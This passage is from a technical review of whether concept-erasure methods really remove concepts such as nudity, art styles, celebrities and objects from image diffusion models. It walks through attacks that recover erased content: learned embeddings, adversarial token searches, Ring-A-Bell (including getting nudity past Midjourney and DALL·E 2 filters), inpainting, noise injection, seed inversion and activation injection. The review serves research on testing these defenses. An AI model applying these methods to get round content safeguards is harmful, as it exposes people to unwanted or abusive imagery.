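The two inference-time methods suppressed the objects less, and the objects came back more completely. Ordinary Textual Inversion failed against both, however, because its loss contains only the prediction for the prompt, which a negative prompt does not change. The search therefore finds a word embedding that represents a church well, but the guidance formula still pushes the image away from churches.

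Pham and colleagues used their knowledge of the safeguard to set a different goal. With s for the erased concept, they looked for a v that makes

ε(z, s, t) + α × [ε(z, v, t) − ε(z, s, t)]

as close as possible to

ε(z, t) + α × [ε(z, s, t) − ε(z, t)]

The first expression is what the program computes for the new word with the negative prompt switched on. The second is what it would compute for "church" with the negative prompt switched off. Suppose again that the model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 for "church", and that α is 7.5. The second expression is then 4.7, and the first reaches 4.7 only if the prediction for v is 1.32:

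0.8 + 7.5 × (1.32 − 0.8) = 4.7

So the new word has to be more church-like than "church" itself. Safe Latent Diffusion takes more work because each of its corrections depends on the earlier ones. Pham and colleagues approximated them from a sample of 35 noise levels. The method's strongest setting was the hardest of all to get around, but it can change what the whole picture shows.

Neither of these two methods changes the weights, so the concepts are still in the models, and the results can serve as a rough benchmark. When a concept is fully present, Concept Inversion brings recognition to between 76 and 80 percent. With the methods that change the weights, it reached only 40 to 60 percent. Some of that gap may be real damage to the concept, and some may come from the search, which had a different goal in the two cases and may have missed the best word.

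### Objects that did not return

The search brought some objects back much less often than the averages suggest. With Forget-Me-Not, the classifier still recognized churches and English springer spaniels in none of the pictures, and chain saws in 0.2 percent. With Selective Amnesia, it recognized chain saws in only 2 percent. Golf balls reached 28.6 percent with ESD and 18.6 percent with UCE, compared with 96.2 percent for the unedited model. With ESD, the search brought cassette players back almost fully, to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the unedited model.

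In the three Forget-Me-Not cases, Pham and colleagues noticed that the edited model also drew unrelated things badly. When Selective Amnesia was used to suppress nudity, the attack raised the average count of exposed body parts only from 2.5 to 5, but the edit had also harmed the model's performance on unrelated concepts. A model that draws everything poorly will resist this attack, so its resistance is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

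The failure to bring back golf balls after UCE needs a different explanation. UCE changes only the keys and values, so the search most likely did not find a word whose keys and values were close enough to the old ones in all the layers at once. If so, the attack failed even though the model could still generate golf balls.

### How much the example pictures contribute

The controls with film characters and left-out digits suggest that Textual Inversion works much worse for things a model has never learned. But other results suggest that the example pictures still contribute to the recovery. The learned word for "church" in the ESD model produced recognizable churches more often than the real word did in the unedited model. Pham and colleagues had 50 people rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was in a given artist's style. Erasure lowered the average to 1.31, and Concept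 Inversion raised it to 3.7, above the score for the unedited model's own imitations. A learned word may be a better prompt than an artist's name, or it may have picked up details of the style from the six sample paintings. In the second case, the recovery rates somewhat overstate how much the edited model retained.

The results for faces are less open to this doubt, because the recovered detection rates stayed below the original one. A celebrity detector recognized Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie in 90.9 percent of the unedited model's pictures. The methods reduced this to between 0 and 44.7 percent, and Concept Inversion raised it to between 47 and 77 percent.

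For nudity, the detector found an average of about 100 exposed body parts for the unedited model, 26 after erasure and 171 after the attack. The last number is hard to compare with the first because Pham and colleagues put the learned word in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts, including the many that would not otherwise have led to nudity.

### Does erasure work as an input filter?

From these results, Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure methods behave like input filters, which block particular prompts and leave the concept in place behind them. In the first version of the paper they wrote that the methods merely remap the concept to other embeddings. Pham and colleagues toned this down in the conference version, which speaks of "some degree of input filtering". There they also explain the idea in terms of probabilities. The overall probability that a model draws a picture x is

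P(x) = Σ P(x | y) P(y)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs y. To remove a concept, a developer would have to lower P(x) for every picture that shows it. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, so the methods lower P(x | y) for a few chosen inputs, such as the concept's name and some related prompts.

Several observations fit the filter idea. All seven methods worked well when the prompt named the concept, but all of them failed on average when it did not. A word embedding trained to bring Van Gogh's style out of a model edited to remove it also produced that style in unedited Stable Diffusion. Users could also place the recovered concepts in new scenes about as well as with the original model.

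The transfer to the original model is weaker evidence than it first appears. The two models share most of their weights, so even an embedding that gave the edited model new information would probably work in both. A pure filter would also leave every other input unaffected, but these edits do not. ESD lowered recognition of objects it was not supposed to erase, and ESD-u changes parts of the denoiser that no prompt passes through directly. The weaker wording therefore fits the evidence better. UCE edits only the entry point for text, so it is almost literally a filter. Methods that retrain the denoiser also alter some of what lies behind that entry point, but these experiments do not measure how much.

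### Searching over real prompts

Most users of a commercial image service could not enter a learned embedding, so other attacks look for strings of ordinary tokens that anyone could type. These attacks are also less likely to re-teach the model the concept, because a short string can carry little information about what a church looks like. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of roughly 49,000 tokens, so three tokens carry at most about 47 bits.

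Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, a different group from the one behind Forget-Me-Not, developed an attack of this kind named UnlearnDiffAtk. They start from the observation that an image generator can also classify pictures. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | x) ∝ exp(−average of ‖n − ε(z, c, t)‖²)

where z is a noisy latent of the picture x. A prompt fits a picture well if it helps the model predict the noise in that picture. The attacker takes one picture of the erased concept and looks for the prompt that the edited model would most readily assign to it. The full formula compares each prompt with all the others, but Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound in which those other prompts no longer matter. What remains to minimize is the same loss as in Concept Inversion, with the search restricted to real tokens.

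The attack adds tokens before the user's prompt, five for nudity and three for styles and objects. In each of 40 rounds, the program uses the model's gradients to adjust the added tokens' embeddings, then maps the results to real tokens. The attack requires the edited model's weights and took about 26 minutes per prompt in the nudity test. The example picture can come from the internet or another generator. When Zhang and colleagues used pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to attack a model based on version 1.4, the success rate for churches was the same.

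With ESD, the attack raised the share of 50 prompts that produced the erased object from 14 to 60 percent for churches, from 4 to 54 percent for parachutes, and from 2 to 24 percent for garbage trucks. With Forget-Me-Not, each of the four tested objects appeared for at least 96 percent of the prompts, including churches, which Concept Inversion had not recovered at all. But 52 percent of the church prompts produced churches in this version of Forget-Me-Not even without an attack, so the two teams evidently attacked models from which churches had been erased to very different degrees.

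The success rates that Zhang and colleagues report include prompts that worked without an attack. For UCE, 94 percent of prompts produced Van Gogh's style with the attack, but 62 percent did so without it. For ESD, the rates were 32 percent with the attack and 2 percent without it. The search therefore added about 30 percentage points in both models.

Prompting4Debugging, or P4D, guides the search with the original model instead of a picture. According to Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, it looks for a prompt p′ that minimizes

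‖ε_old(z, p, t) − ε_edited(z, p′, t)‖²

where p is a prompt that produces the unwanted content in the original. The attacker therefore needs both models, which is no obstacle when the original is public. In *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), about half of the I2P prompts that safeguards had handled turned out to have a variant that got past them.

Hsu and colleagues' own attack, Ring-A-Bell, needs neither the edited model nor the original. It uses only a text encoder. The attacker writes pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as a violent scene and a peaceful one, and encodes them. Averaging the differences gives a direction for the concept:

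d = average of [f(prompt with the concept) − f(prompt without it)]

Here f is the encoder. The attacker adds a multiple of d to the code of some starting prompt p and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, to find a string of real tokens p′ whose code comes closest to the result:

minimize ‖f(p′) − [f(p) + η d]‖²

The attacker finds the prompts without using the model under attack, so the same prompts can be used to test any generator. Hsu and colleagues also got nude images from Midjourney and DALL·E 2 after changing words that those services block.

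On 95 prompts selected for nudity, Ring-A-Bell raised the share of nude images from 12.6 to 35.8 percent for ESD, from 4.2 to 34.7 percent for negative prompts, and from 2.1 to 42.1 percent for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. It also raised the share from 52.6 to 93.7 percent in the unedited model, so part of the increase comes from the new prompts eliciting nudity more strongly even without suppression. ESD still blocked much of the nudity, since its share on the new prompts was less than half the unedited model's.

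### Rewording the request

Some prompts bring an erased concept back without any search. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion using plain descriptions such as "an image of a small red metallic car". Its 5,056 prompts combined 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colors and three materials. After an object had supposedly been erased, an image classifier still found it in 23 to 34 percent of the pictures, compared with 93 percent for the unedited model. In one example, models that no longer drew a bird when given the prompt "a bird" still drew one for "a red bird".

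Erasing a broad category often had little effect on its members. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then asked for specific kinds, such as cars and buses, a classifier recognized a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of the pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with 96 percent for the unedited model. Erasure worked better for some categories. For kitchen objects, the rate fell from 95 percent to between 59 and 66 percent.

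Whether a car counts as a recovered vehicle is debatable, because the developer never specified cars as something to erase. If the aim was only to disable the word "vehicle", the edit succeeded. But these results are among the clearest available evidence of what the model retains, because such a plain prompt cannot have given it the ability to draw cars.

A developer could respond by listing every variant and erasing them all. Erasing the variants one after another worked better than erasing them together. After Saha and colleagues erased 63 descriptions of couches, such as "red couch", in a single edit, the models still drew a couch when asked for one.

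### Training against the attacks

Another response is to erase the concept through adversarial training, in which a program searches for inputs that defeat the current model, trains the model to withstand them, and searches again. In AdvUnlearn, as described in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the program looks for a prompt for which the edited model predicts nearly the same noise as the original model does for the concept's name. It then trains the edited model on that prompt in place of the name. STEREO is also based on adversarial training. RECE does something similar without training, by repeating UCE's closed-form edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back.

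*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compares these defenses and its own method on nudity. The method records the activations that pictures of nude people produce in chosen layers and finds the few directions along which those activations vary most. It then marks out a box containing the middle 90 percent of them along each direction. Training may change the layer's response freely inside the box, but a penalty limits the change in the protected regions beside it. For a change ΔW in the layer's weights, interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, gives an upper limit on ‖ΔW a‖ for every activation a in a protected region, and training pushes that limit down. This mathematical guarantee covers only what the developer wants to keep, and Miksa and colleagues write that it does not establish whether the unwanted concept is gone.

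The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced nudity.

| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 86.3 |
| UCE | 20.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 | 70.5 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 41.9 | 5.3 | 66.3 |
| RECE | 4.2 | 53.1 | 9.5 | 46.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
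| BARRIER | 3.2 | 37.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 |

Prompts rarely got nudity out of the AdvUnlearn model, but Concept Inversion brought it back in two thirds of attempts, so the model could still draw it. Concept Inversion succeeded at the same rate against MACE, which does not train against attacks. AdvUnlearn's training against prompts therefore gave no advantage over MACE when the attacker could supply embeddings.

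This is to be expected from how the training works. ESD sets a target only for the concept's name. Adversarial training also sets targets for the inputs its own search finds, but not for kinds of input the search never tries. Saha and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since AdvUnlearn was one of the methods that left models still drawing cars after "vehicle" was erased. A search that starts from "vehicle" and looks for strange prompts with the same effect is not especially likely to try "car".

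BARRIER is much less resistant to prompt searches than AdvUnlearn, but Concept Inversion succeeded against it in only 13.7 percent of attempts, even though the model was not trained against any attack. Resistance to an attack is better evidence about a model's knowledge when the model was not trained against that attack. The evidence is still limited here, because UnlearnDiffAtk brought nudity back in 38 percent of attempts, which shows that BARRIER did not remove the concept either.

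STEREO is the only method in the table that holds all three attacks to a few percent. Miksa and colleagues find this unsurprising because STEREO was optimized directly against such attacks. They also took their test setup from the STEREO paper. Both points are reasons to want other tests, though neither makes the numbers wrong. Lu and colleagues ran such tests, trying STEREO and RECE against attacks that do not depend on finding a prompt.

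### How far the numbers agree

The AEGIS paper and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also tested the same defenses with UnlearnDiffAtk, again for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report attack success rates, in percent, that differ greatly from those in the BARRIER paper.

| Method | Miksa and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
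|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 43.2 | 80.0 | 73.2 |
| RECE | 53.1 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.4 | 21.1 | 64.8 |
| STEREO | 4.2 | 31.0 | 14.1 |

Even the ranking of the methods changes between tests, with AdvUnlearn doing better than STEREO in Yin and colleagues' test and far worse in Li and colleagues'. The prompts probably explain part of this, because the unedited model produced nudity for all of them in the second and third columns but for only 90 percent in the first. Li and colleagues also applied every method to the denoiser to make the comparison fair, which may have put AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage. The 3.4 percent success rate therefore describes one edited model tested on one set of prompts and shouldn't be generalized to AdvUnlearn as a whole.

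Both papers argue that the existing defenses train on too small a part of the concept. Li and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's noise prediction considerably for "naked" but little for "sexual" and "erotic". During training, AEGIS therefore searches for an adversarial prompt, as AdvUnlearn does, and for an embedding meant to lie near the center of the whole family of words. This embedding replaces the concept's name in ESD's training target. A further term keeps the weights close to their old values when that goal conflicts with the erasure. In Li and colleagues' test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS 8.5 percent of the time, P4D 12.1 percent and Ring-A-Bell 3.5 percent. All three attacks search for prompts, so these results don't show whether AEGIS shares AdvUnlearn's weakness to learned embeddings.

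Yin and colleagues tried to measure the coverage directly. They wrote 200 prompts that produce nudity, encoded them, and computed how far the center of each defense's training attacks lay from the center of those prompts. AdvUnlearn's 1,000 attacks were 108 units away. Their own method, S-GRACE, starts its search from related phrases supplied by a language model, and its 32 attacks were 23 units away. Across the five defenses they compared, those with smaller distances always had lower attack success rates, while the number of training attacks made no consistent difference. The comparison favors S-GRACE because that method explicitly pulls its training attacks toward the concept in the encoder's space. Still, the results make it plausible that a defense's strength depends more on where its training attacks lie than on how many it uses.

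Broader concepts are harder to suppress fully. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against S-GRACE in 12.7 percent of attempts for nudity, 37.6 percent for violence and 73.5 percent for illegal activity. Without an attack, the rate for illegal activity was only 12.2 percent, so testing with ordinary prompts would have given a developer little warning.

Textual Inversion can supply some of what a generator never learned, so a model that had never seen a nude person might still produce something recognizable if an attacker gave it an embedding learned from photographs. If an edited model such as STEREO's almost never does, one possible reason is that training has taught it to steer away from nudity, which requires some remaining sensitivity to what nudity looks like. Researchers could test this by running Concept Inversion on a generator trained without nude pictures and comparing the two success rates.

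## Recovering a concept through images, noise and activations

Learned embeddings and odd strings of tokens attack a generator through its text input, and defenses such as STEREO train against such attacks. Other tests keep the ordinary prompt or leave it blank, and instead change the unfinished picture, the random noise, or the activations inside the network. If a concept returns this way, the edit probably changed how the model responds to words more than what it can draw. But some of these tests give the model much of the picture it is supposed to produce.

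### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two models of what an edit might do. They fit the guidance formula, which steers generation, roughly, toward pictures x for which

P(x) × P(c | x)^α

is large. P(x) is how probable the model finds the picture without any prompt, P(c | x) is how well the picture matches the prompt c, and α is the guidance scale. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit changes the second factor. The model still treats churches as plausible pictures, but the word "church" no longer leads to them. In "destruction-based removal", the edit lowers the first factor for every picture of a church. The word still pulls in the old direction, but the model finds churches so improbable that it settles on something nearby.

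Avoidance should leave the concept recoverable by any method that doesn't depend on the word. Destruction should block most methods, but also do more harm to similar concepts. It still isn't removal in the strict sense, because the model may be using its ability to recognize churches to rate them as improbable.

Lu and colleagues tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including gradient ascent and the task vector method, on ten objects and three art styles.

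### Giving the model part of a picture

Image generators can fill in a missing part of a picture, a task called inpainting. Lu and colleagues masked the middle of pictures that showed the erased concept and had the edited models fill the gap. For all seven methods, a classifier recognized the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results, compared with 77.7 percent for the unedited model.

These rates greatly overstate how well the concept was recovered, because the classifier saw the whole picture, and a church with a badly filled hole in its front is still recognizably a church. The model edited by gradient ascent drew the concept for only 0.6 percent of ordinary prompts but scored 61.7 percent here, so the visible border probably accounts for most of the score. CLIP similarity between the filled area and the concept's name excludes the border. It averaged 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9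 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. Gradient ascent scored 24.8, about the same as for its ordinary pictures, which almost never show the concept. The task vector result is more surprising, because that model had resisted Textual Inversion but still filled in recognizable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

In another probe, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture from the resulting noisy latent. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept, with figures from the study's preprint. The unedited model scores 78.0%. The second-to-last column shows results for a probe that adds noise, and the last column shows the recognition rate for unrelated concepts.

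| Method | Ordinary prompt | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
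| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

RECE looked robust when Lu and colleagues attacked it with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts that bring back the erased concept and succeeded only 7.2 percent of the time. But with a head start of five steps, the concept came back in more than a third of the pictures. A defense that resists a search for prompts can therefore still fail a test that needs no search.

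The head start supplies information, because the original model has begun to lay out the picture by the time it stops. Its effect seems to differ between methods. Five more steps from the original model raise the rate for ESD-u only from 32.5 to 36.9 percent, so the ESD-u model evidently produces most of the object itself. For STEREO, the rate rises from 3.2 to 21.2 percent. Either the original model has laid out most of the object by then, or the STEREO model has too few steps left to steer away from it. The low rates for gradient ascent show that not every model will turn an unfinished picture of a church into a church.

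### What resistance costs

The methods that best resist recovery of an erased concept also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. UCE keeps 75.0 percent accuracy on unrelated concepts, but the erased concept returns in 62.1 percent of pictures after ten steps. With gradient ascent, the erased concept returns in 3.2 percent of pictures, but accuracy on unrelated concepts is only 52.2 percent. STEREO does about as much damage as gradient ascent.

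General damage to the models must explain some of this resistance, but it can't explain most of it. If gradient ascent had only made the model worse overall, the erased concept would have fallen to about 52 percent, roughly the level of the unrelated concepts, and not to 3 percent. The damage is concentrated on the erased concept but spills over to others. One likely reason is that whatever the network uses to draw a church's stone walls and arched windows also serves castles and town halls, so an edit that makes churches improbable weakens those too. Lu and colleagues say that destruction tends to affect related concepts more, and that it is often unclear what the developer should want. For example, it is unclear whether a model that has lost Van Gogh should also lose Edvard Munch.

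Seven methods are a small sample for inferring a general law. The task vector method harms unrelated concepts less than STEREO does, scoring 60.4 percent on them, and it resists the ten-step test better. The abstract of Lu and colleagues' preprint described a tension between robustness and few side effects, but this no longer appears in the abstract of the conference version.

### What appears instead

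Lu and colleagues also examined the pictures an edited model generates in place of an erased concept. They edited the model at a series of increasing strengths, generated 25 pictures per concept at each strength, and measured how far these were from the original model's pictures in CLIP's embedding space. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the pictures tended to converge on one replacement. With ESD, the pictures moved away under weak edits and changed little after that, and they stayed varied, much like what the model generates with no prompt.

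The two models predict different replacements for an erased concept. If the word "church" still steers generation toward churches but churches have become improbable, the nearest plausible thing should appear repeatedly. If the word no longer steers generation toward churches, as in avoidance, almost anything can appear. The test isn't decisive because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, avoidance can also produce consistent replacements. With UCE, for example, the developer chooses the substitute.

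### Adding noise along the way

The probe that supplies the least information adds random noise during generation. After each denoising step, the program computes

new latent = (latent − predicted noise) + η × fresh random noise

with η between 1.0 and 1.85. The prompt stays the same, and nobody shows the model a picture or computes a gradient. The noise knocks the half-finished image off its usual path, sometimes into a region from which the model goes on to draw the erased concept. This is how Lu and colleagues retrieved the church that two input searches had missed.

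Since random noise contains nothing about churches, a church that appears this way must come from the model. However, the rates overstate how often a single run recovers the concept, because Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times and kept the picture closest to the concept's name. They also found that the concept returned fairly often without unusual amounts of noise. With their standard deterministic sampler, the edited models almost never drew the concept. With DDPM, an ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step, it appeared in 13.0 percent of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9 percent for UCE and 20.4 percent for ESD-x. For UCE, the extra noise added only about a further five percentage points. So part of the apparent erasure depended on the choice of sampler, which any user of a public model can change without intending an attack.

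Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the edited model still gives weak signals of the concept in some regions, which is the point in dispute. Even if that assumption holds, the probability could be far too small to matter.

In the conference version, Lu and colleagues added a probe that steers image generation with a small classifier. They trained the classifier to tell whether a noisy latent contains the concept, and at each step they moved the latent in the direction that made the classifier more confident that it does. Using this and added noise, they recovered the concept in 75.6 percent of pictures for UCE and 73.3 percent for ESD-x, but only 20.3 percent for STEREO and 4.1 percent for gradient ascent. The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it can contribute some of what the edited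 model lacks. Still, the methods rank in much the same order as before, with gradient ascent and STEREO among the most resistant.

### Working back to the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture. Diffusion inversion runs this process backwards to look for the starting noise, or seed, from which the model would generate a given picture. An attacker can invert a photograph of a church through the edited model and check whether the model regenerates the church from the resulting seed.

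Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, did this for nine erasure methods and six concepts. They reasoned that a good redrawing proves little if the seed is bizarre, so they also measured how probable the seed was. Seeds are normally lists of 16,384 independent random numbers, and the negative log-likelihood of a seed z is

½‖z‖² + constant

A lower value means a more probable seed. Random seeds average about 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 90. The researchers compared the seeds of pictures of the erased concept with the seeds of ordinary photographs by dividing one group's distance from random noise by the other's. A ratio near 1 means the edit has not pushed the concept into an improbable region.

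On average, the edited models redrew the pictures well, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels, or a typical error of about 6 percent of the full brightness range. The highest ratio for any method and concept was 2.49, for parachutes with ESD, and many ratios were close to those of the unedited model. With the EraseDiff method, the seeds of the supposedly erased nude pictures averaged 24,400 and those of ordinary photographs 24,900, so the nude pictures had more probable seeds.

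Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the concept persists in the model and that erasing it fully may be intractable. Their numbers support a narrower conclusion. A score of 24,400 is about twelve standard deviations from the average for random noise, so neither group of seeds would turn up by chance. The seeds are "likely" only compared with those of other inverted pictures. The inversion also used the target picture and its caption. Rusanovsky and colleagues use "memory" to mean any ability to generate the picture, whether it comes from training on the concept or from general skill at drawing.

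A second experiment of theirs strengthens the doubt. They started from the latent of an unrelated picture, adjusted it until the decoder turned it into the target, and then inverted the result to get a seed. Very different starting pictures gave different seeds, but a model that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style produced almost the same Van Gogh from each of them. They take this to mean there are many memories to erase, but it could equally mean that the procedure can write a target picture into almost any seed.

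### A control with an untrained network

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, removed the text from the process altogether. Inverting with the concept's name fails, because the edited model works against the name, and inverting with a blank prompt normally accumulates errors. To see why, let a_t be the share of the clean picture's signal, in squared terms, that remains at noise level t. It starts at 1 and falls toward 0. An exact inversion has to satisfy

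z_t = √(a_t / a_{t−1}) z_{t−1} + b_t ε(z_t, t)

where b_t is a number that depends only on the noise schedule. The unknown z_t is on both sides, so standard inversion cheats slightly and uses the noise prediction for z_{t−1} instead. TINA starts from that estimate and makes 25 small corrections at each of 50 steps, until the two sides nearly agree.

The attack worked on every suppression method the researchers tried. Against STEREO, it restored nudity in 81.0 percent of attempts, compared with 25.4 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk and 16.9 percent for Concept Inversion, two other attacks. It restored the tench, a kind of fish, in 72 percent of attempts against STEREO, compared with 2 percent for Concept Inversion. Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists.

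Five months later, the same researchers showed in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that the attack's success doesn't prove a network still contains the concept. They ran the attack on an untrained network with random weights, and it reconstructed pictures of Taylor Swift surprisingly well.

The inversion formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. The second term then disappears, and the steps multiply out to

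z_T = √a_T z_0

The "starting noise" is the target picture scaled down until it is very faint. Generating from this seed reverses the steps and scales the picture back up. A random network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues saw the same shrinkage. The latent's squared length fell during inversion, although it should grow as noise replaces the picture.

TINA+ tries to rule out such shortcuts. If D is the number of entries in the latent, then adding noise in the normal way gives an expected squared length of

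a_t ‖z_0‖² + (1 − a_t) D

and the new attack penalizes any latent that falls more than ten standard deviations below this. It also skips the first tenth of the inversion by adding ordinary random noise to the target picture. With both changes, the random network's attempts at Taylor Swift no longer passed a celebrity detector in the three examples that Xiang and colleagues show.

TINA+ still brought nudity back in 97.5 percent of attempts against models edited with STEREO and 92.4 percent with AdvUnlearn, and it brought churches back in 78 to 94 percent across eight methods. This is better evidence than TINA gave, but the control is still easy to pass, because a random network has learned nothing about pictures of any kind. A network that had learned towers, stone and sky but never churches might redraw a church from a suitable seed without relying on a faint copy, and the length test would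 not detect this. It is also a little suspicious that TINA+ had such similar success against all eight church models, because UnlearnDiffAtk's success against the same models ranged from 4 to 98 percent, so the edits differ a great deal.

The results for celebrities suggest that recovery does depend on the edited weights. TINA+ recovered Elon Musk in 98 percent of attempts with ESD but only 46 percent with STEREO. If the seed had supplied the whole face, the two rates should have been about equal. The rates were 96 and 94 percent for Taylor Swift, and 94 and 64 percent for the singer Adam Lambert. Five prompt-based attacks recovered none of the three from the STEREO models, so resistance to prompts was a poor predictor of how the models would respond to seeds.

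Weng and colleagues also tested inverted seeds in M-ErasureBench. When the attacker had access to the edited weights and used either an empty prompt or the single word "image", nearly all object categories came back more than half the time. Without that access, most still came back that often with an empty prompt. A seed that works on a model the attacker has never examined suggests that, without a prompt, the edited model follows nearly the same path from noise to picture as the original, as avoidance predicts. This holds even if the seed itself contains much of the picture.

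### Injecting a direction from the original model

An inverted seed is made for one picture and can store its layout. Shi and colleagues' test, SAE-Audit, gives the edited model much less information. It adds one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the same for every prompt, image location and denoising step. This signal can't contain a layout, so the edited model has to supply the shape and position of a cat, for example, itself.

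To find the signal, they wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same street. They recorded the original model's activations for both and chose the three blocks of the denoiser, out of 38, where the difference was clearest. For each block, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model only and used it to read both models. A feature scores highly if it responded reliably to the concept before the edit and stopped afterwards:

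score = (|m_old| / spread) × (1 − m_edited / m_old)

Here m is the average difference in the feature between the two prompts of a pair, and the spread measures how much that difference varies in the original model. The ratio in the second bracket stays between 0 and 1. If a feature's difference falls from 2.0 to 0.2, for example, it has lost 90 percent of its response, so it gets 90 percent of its possible score. Shi and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features per block, set each to the original model's average difference, and converted the result back into a direction in activation space. They chose the injection strength on one set of scenes and tested it on another.

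As a control, they put the same values on randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the real direction beat the random one by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. Of the 78 combinations of six methods and 13 concepts, 67 had enough usable pictures. The table gives detection rates in percent for six of the concepts; a dash marks a combination that could not be tested.

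| Concept | Unedited | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
| Nudity | 91 | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |
| Seurat's style | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| Monet's style | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random directions almost never worked, except for bicycles with SDErasure, where they reached 44 percent. Overall, Shi and colleagues recovered 40 of the 67 combinations. They recovered 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted material.

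The results for bicycles and Monet are weaker evidence of a hidden concept and a lost one than their scores suggest. In the four models where bicycles returned every time, the injection filled the picture with repeated bicycle frames and crowded out the person the prompt had asked for. The detector counted these pictures as successes, and it sometimes did the same for pictures with cat fur but no cat. Monet's brushwork returned when the researchers injected the plain average difference between the two sets of activations, without reducing it to a few features. Across all the styles, this denser signal worked in 37 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the sparse one. Monet's zeros therefore reflect the probe's limits at least as much as the model's.

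The choice of blocks mattered too. Shi and colleagues ranked them by two rules, which recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations. The total of 40 takes the better result for each combination on the same test scenes, and they call the comparison exploratory for this and similar reasons. The injection worked much less often in a new test with the procedure fixed in advance. For cats after UCE, it worked in 7 of 48 pictures (15 percent), compared with 76 percent in the original comparison and none for the random direction. This fell short of their 20-point threshold. In a separate sample that people judged, 10 of 20 pictures showed a recognizable cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction. The effect is therefore real, though probably smaller than the main table shows.

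A low recovery rate also doesn't show that little of the concept is left. Shi and colleagues tested the same edited model with two rules for selecting features, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Cats returned in 8 of 48 pictures with their own rule and in 21 of 48 with the scoring rule from SAeUron.

Five of the six methods change only the cross-attention weights. An injection further inside the network can bypass such an edit, which may be why it works so often. ESD-u, the exception, resisted better, with recovery rates of 10 percent for cats and 18 percent for fire hydrants. But bicycles, trucks, nudity, Seurat's style and stormtroopers from *Star Wars* all met the recovery criterion even after ESD-u, so changing deeper weights doesn't reliably prevent recovery.

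The direction comes from a model that knows the concept, and it can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the edited model is using its own remaining knowledge of cats or assembling a cat from what the injection supplies. The random control doesn't settle this, since a random direction carries no information about cats. Directions for the wrong concept worked only 4 percent of the time on average, which shows that the content of the signal matters, but doesn't show how much of the cat the signal contains. A fixed signal with no layout seems unlikely to be enough on its own to produce a whole cat in the right scene, but it might be enough for isolated fur or bicycle frames.

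There is little evidence on newer generators. In a pilot on a version of Flux edited to stop it generating English springer spaniels, the dogs appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction and in 8 of 48 with a random one.

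## Further training revives erased concepts

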